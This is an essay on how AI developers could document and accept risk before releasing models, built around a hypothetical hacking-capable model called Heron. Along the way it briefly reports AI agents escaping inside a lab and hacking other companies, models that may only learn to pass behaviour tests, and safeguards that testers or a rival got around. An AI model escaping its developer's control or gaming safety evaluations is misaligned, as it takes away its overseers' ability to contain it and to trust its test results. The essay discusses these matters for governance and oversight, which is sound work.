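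| Dissent | The head of security testing objects that the engineers first expected three criminal customers a year, and changed this to one after seeing that three would break the limit | Yes |
| Signer | Ruth Adeyemi, chief executive | Yes |
| Conditions and expiry | Larkfield sells only to organisations it has checked. The acceptance lapses after six months | Yes |
| Events that reopen it | A second criminal customer within a year; testers getting past the filters more than 10% of the time; any hospital attack traced to Heron; training that improves its hacking | Yes |

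Heron's other dangers would need entries of their own, and somebody would have to add them up.

The head of testing has a good point, since an estimate that lands exactly on the limit deserves suspicion. Adeyemi signs anyway, but in response makes the discovery of a second criminal customer a reason to reopen the decision. How well that condition works depends on how well Larkfield can spot criminals. If it catches one in five, about ten criminal groups will have had access by the time it catches the second.

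A willing developer could complete eight of the eleven entries today. For the other three, it would need a better way to estimate risk, a limit that other people had agreed to, and somebody entitled to speak for the patients.

### From a limit to a test

Nobody can test directly whether a model will cause more than one attack a century. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes translating such a limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold is for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the other is for the safeguards, such as the share of attackers the filters stop. When a model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards have to reach the second.

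Suppose Heron's successor is better at hacking, and up to 20% of the groups that get past its filters could succeed only because of its help, compared with 10% for Heron. With one criminal customer a year, Larkfield stays within its limit only if the filters let through at most 5% of groups, instead of 10%. If Larkfield can't improve the filters that much, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development.

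The scores mean little unless they are connected to real attacks. One suggestion is to ask experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points, then use those tasks as the test. This is better than picking a round number on an existing benchmark, although it still relies on the experts' guesses.

As an example of a limit, Campos and colleagues suggest at most a 10% chance per year that an AI model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They define such a limit as the total risk that society will accept from AI. If five developers each used the whole allowance, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 41% a year. Somebody has to divide the total, as aviation regulators did with catastrophic failures, and no developer can do that alone. Campos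 and colleagues say regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, but that companies should state their own limits in the meantime.

Most leading developers use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's "High" level. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared the two approaches and thought limits on risk were more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies set a limit on risk, use it to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. This seems right for now. Larkfield can measure Heron's hacking score in a day, but without a limit on risk, nobody could say why the threshold should be 60% and not 80%.

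### When the probabilities are guesses

Multiplying three guesses makes the result look more rigorous than it is, but Larkfield would also be guessing if it released Heron without writing down a number. Writing the guesses down lets people check some of them. Within months, Larkfield should know whether testers are getting past the filters more often than it assumed, and it may know whether criminals are opening accounts.

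This reply works much less well for the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to bound this risk with confidence even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more powerful. An honest estimate might range from negligible to intolerable. The signer would then have to ask, as HSE does when it has no usable number, whether anybody has controls they would trust to work.

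A safety case is one way to answer that question. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that such a case could make for an AI system:

- It is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Controls around it would stop it from causing one.
- It would behave well even if it could cause one.
- AI advisers that have proved trustworthy judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. Heron can already break into computer systems, so Larkfield has to rely on its controls. A developer that can no longer rely on its controls would need the third argument, for which the evidence is poor. Companies report how models score on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

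She thinks companies' claims are too vague to verify, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence. Other developers could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. Larkfield could follow this advice by publishing the results of all 600 attempts to get past its filters, leaving out any methods that criminals could copy. That would be more useful than an assurance that the filters are robust.

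### What a court would do with the record

If criminals use Heron to shut down a hospital, the patients' lawyers will read the head of testing's objection aloud in court. Larkfield's own lawyers can foresee this and may advise everyone to write less.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good records help a careful company. In a 1932 American case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for ignoring a sensible voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, even if its competitors ignored it too. A developer with thorough records could show that it had met the standard.

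As evidence, they cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that documenting good governance could significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. This is expert opinion about another industry, and it doesn't show how AI developers with good records would fare at trial. Larkfield's record could help either side, and the company has to decide how much to write before it knows which side the record will help.

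A legislature could change the incentive by requiring the record and letting courts presume that a missing one would have counted against the developer. Kierans and colleagues suggest a gentler approach, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Developers could earn a similar cap by keeping records that a federal body certifies. But better records would then come at a high price, because victims or taxpayers would have to bear any losses the insurance didn't cover.

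### Updates and internal use

Developers change their models often, and a full review of every update would be impractical and, for most updates, unnecessary. If a new version of Heron scores the same on the hacking tasks and its filters fail no more often, the old estimate still applies, and an engineer can record that on one page. Larkfield should compare each version with the one Adeyemi accepted, not the previous one, because a series of small changes could add up to a large one that nobody has accepted. Larkfield can also do much of the work early. Campos and colleagues note that a developer can set its limit and thresholds before training ends, which leaves only the measurements and the search for unexpected dangers.

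Internal use is a bigger problem, because a model can do harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), prominent opponents of building superhuman AI, write in their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and in August the incidents turned out to be worse than its first statements had implied. A signature required only for public release would not have covered any of these incidents.

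Larkfield therefore needs an earlier acceptance, signed before its staff begin to use Heron. The main hazard would be different, perhaps that Heron misuses its access to the company's own systems, and the safeguards would be permissions and monitoring instead of filters and identity checks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators check such hazards and safeguards from inside the company. They would have access like an employee's, work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns.

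### Amodei's outline

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving an outside authority the power to refuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the most advanced models.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, companies would have to assess each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, which deals with much of the problem above. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or even a training run, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. It would act when a model reached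 a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train". The agency would still have to decide how much risk to accept, because a capability threshold does not specify that.

The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

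These numbers bear on the objection that rivals will go ahead whatever one company does. A company that believes four more weeks of caution would set it back too far can still record that belief and the reasons for it. Signing a record does little harm to a developer's competitive position, whereas waiting may do a lot, so it makes sense to demand signed records from each company now and to impose waiting on all of them by law.

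David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the many small companies that customise models could not. The new state laws avoid much of this problem by applying their main duties only to large developers, though a small company's dangerous model may then escape review.

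In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, the writer Dave Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it has since done. A chief executive in that position gains from a release, and signing a risk acceptance form cannot change that.

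Other critics distrust the government more. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) notes that Amodei proposed giving regulators more power months after the Trump administration "went after his company". Londono's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, had warned in October that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits.

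Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would go further than Amodei and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with the outline that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Keeping them liable rules out a trade like Price-Anderson's. OpenAI's leaders published a plan on the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but Parekh found no role in it for government and no means of enforcement.

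### Three ways to review Fable 5

The American government has already refused a release once, without any of these procedures. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed to make the model safe.

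Suppose first that Anthropic had signed and published a record like Heron's. In it, Anthropic would have stated how often testers got past Fable 5's safeguards and what kind of failure would reopen the decision. Officials, customers and rivals could then have judged whether the new method was worse than what Anthropic had accepted. This design takes almost no time and gives nobody new power. But Anthropic would have been vouching for its own safeguards, and it has been wrong about those before, as when its biological filters were off for contractors.

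If the release had also required an independent reviewer's agreement, someone without shares in Anthropic would have tested the safeguards first. The reviewer might have missed the same flaw, since no tester can try everything. But a reviewer who had examined both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could have told officials whether Anthropic's model was really more dangerous.

Concurrence takes time, and a wait like the ten to twelve weeks before METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report would seriously delay companies that release new models every few months. Reviewers who already worked inside the company could probably be quicker, but they could also become too friendly with it, especially if it paid them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private reviewers, whom the developers would pay. The reviewers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce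 secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

Under the third design, a regulator would have accepted or refused Fable 5 before its release. The regulator would have seen the evidence first, including classified evidence that private reviewers find hard to get. If the law also required it to give reasons and treat similar models alike, it would have had to explain why it suspended one model and not the other, and why it later changed its decision.

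The drawbacks are larger too. The FDA normally takes ten to twelve months to decide on a drug, and by then an AI model may be obsolete. Amodei himself, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The obvious agency for the job, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. A president could also use the power to reward friendly companies and punish others. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional.

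The fear of concentrated power is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the present arrangement, because the White House has shown that it can already stop a model without publishing a reason. A law that required evidence, a written explanation, an end date and a right of appeal would confirm that power but also restrict it. The law would be worse than the present arrangement mainly if it made refusals routine and courts deferred to the agency.

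The three designs can also work together, as they do for launches of nuclear material. A developer could sign alone for small risks, need a reviewer's agreement for larger ones, and go to the regulator when a model might kill thousands of people. The developer should not decide which category its model belongs in, because its estimates will tend to fall just below the threshold for the next category. Heron would probably go to a reviewer, who could start by asking why the expected number of criminal customers had fallen from three to one.
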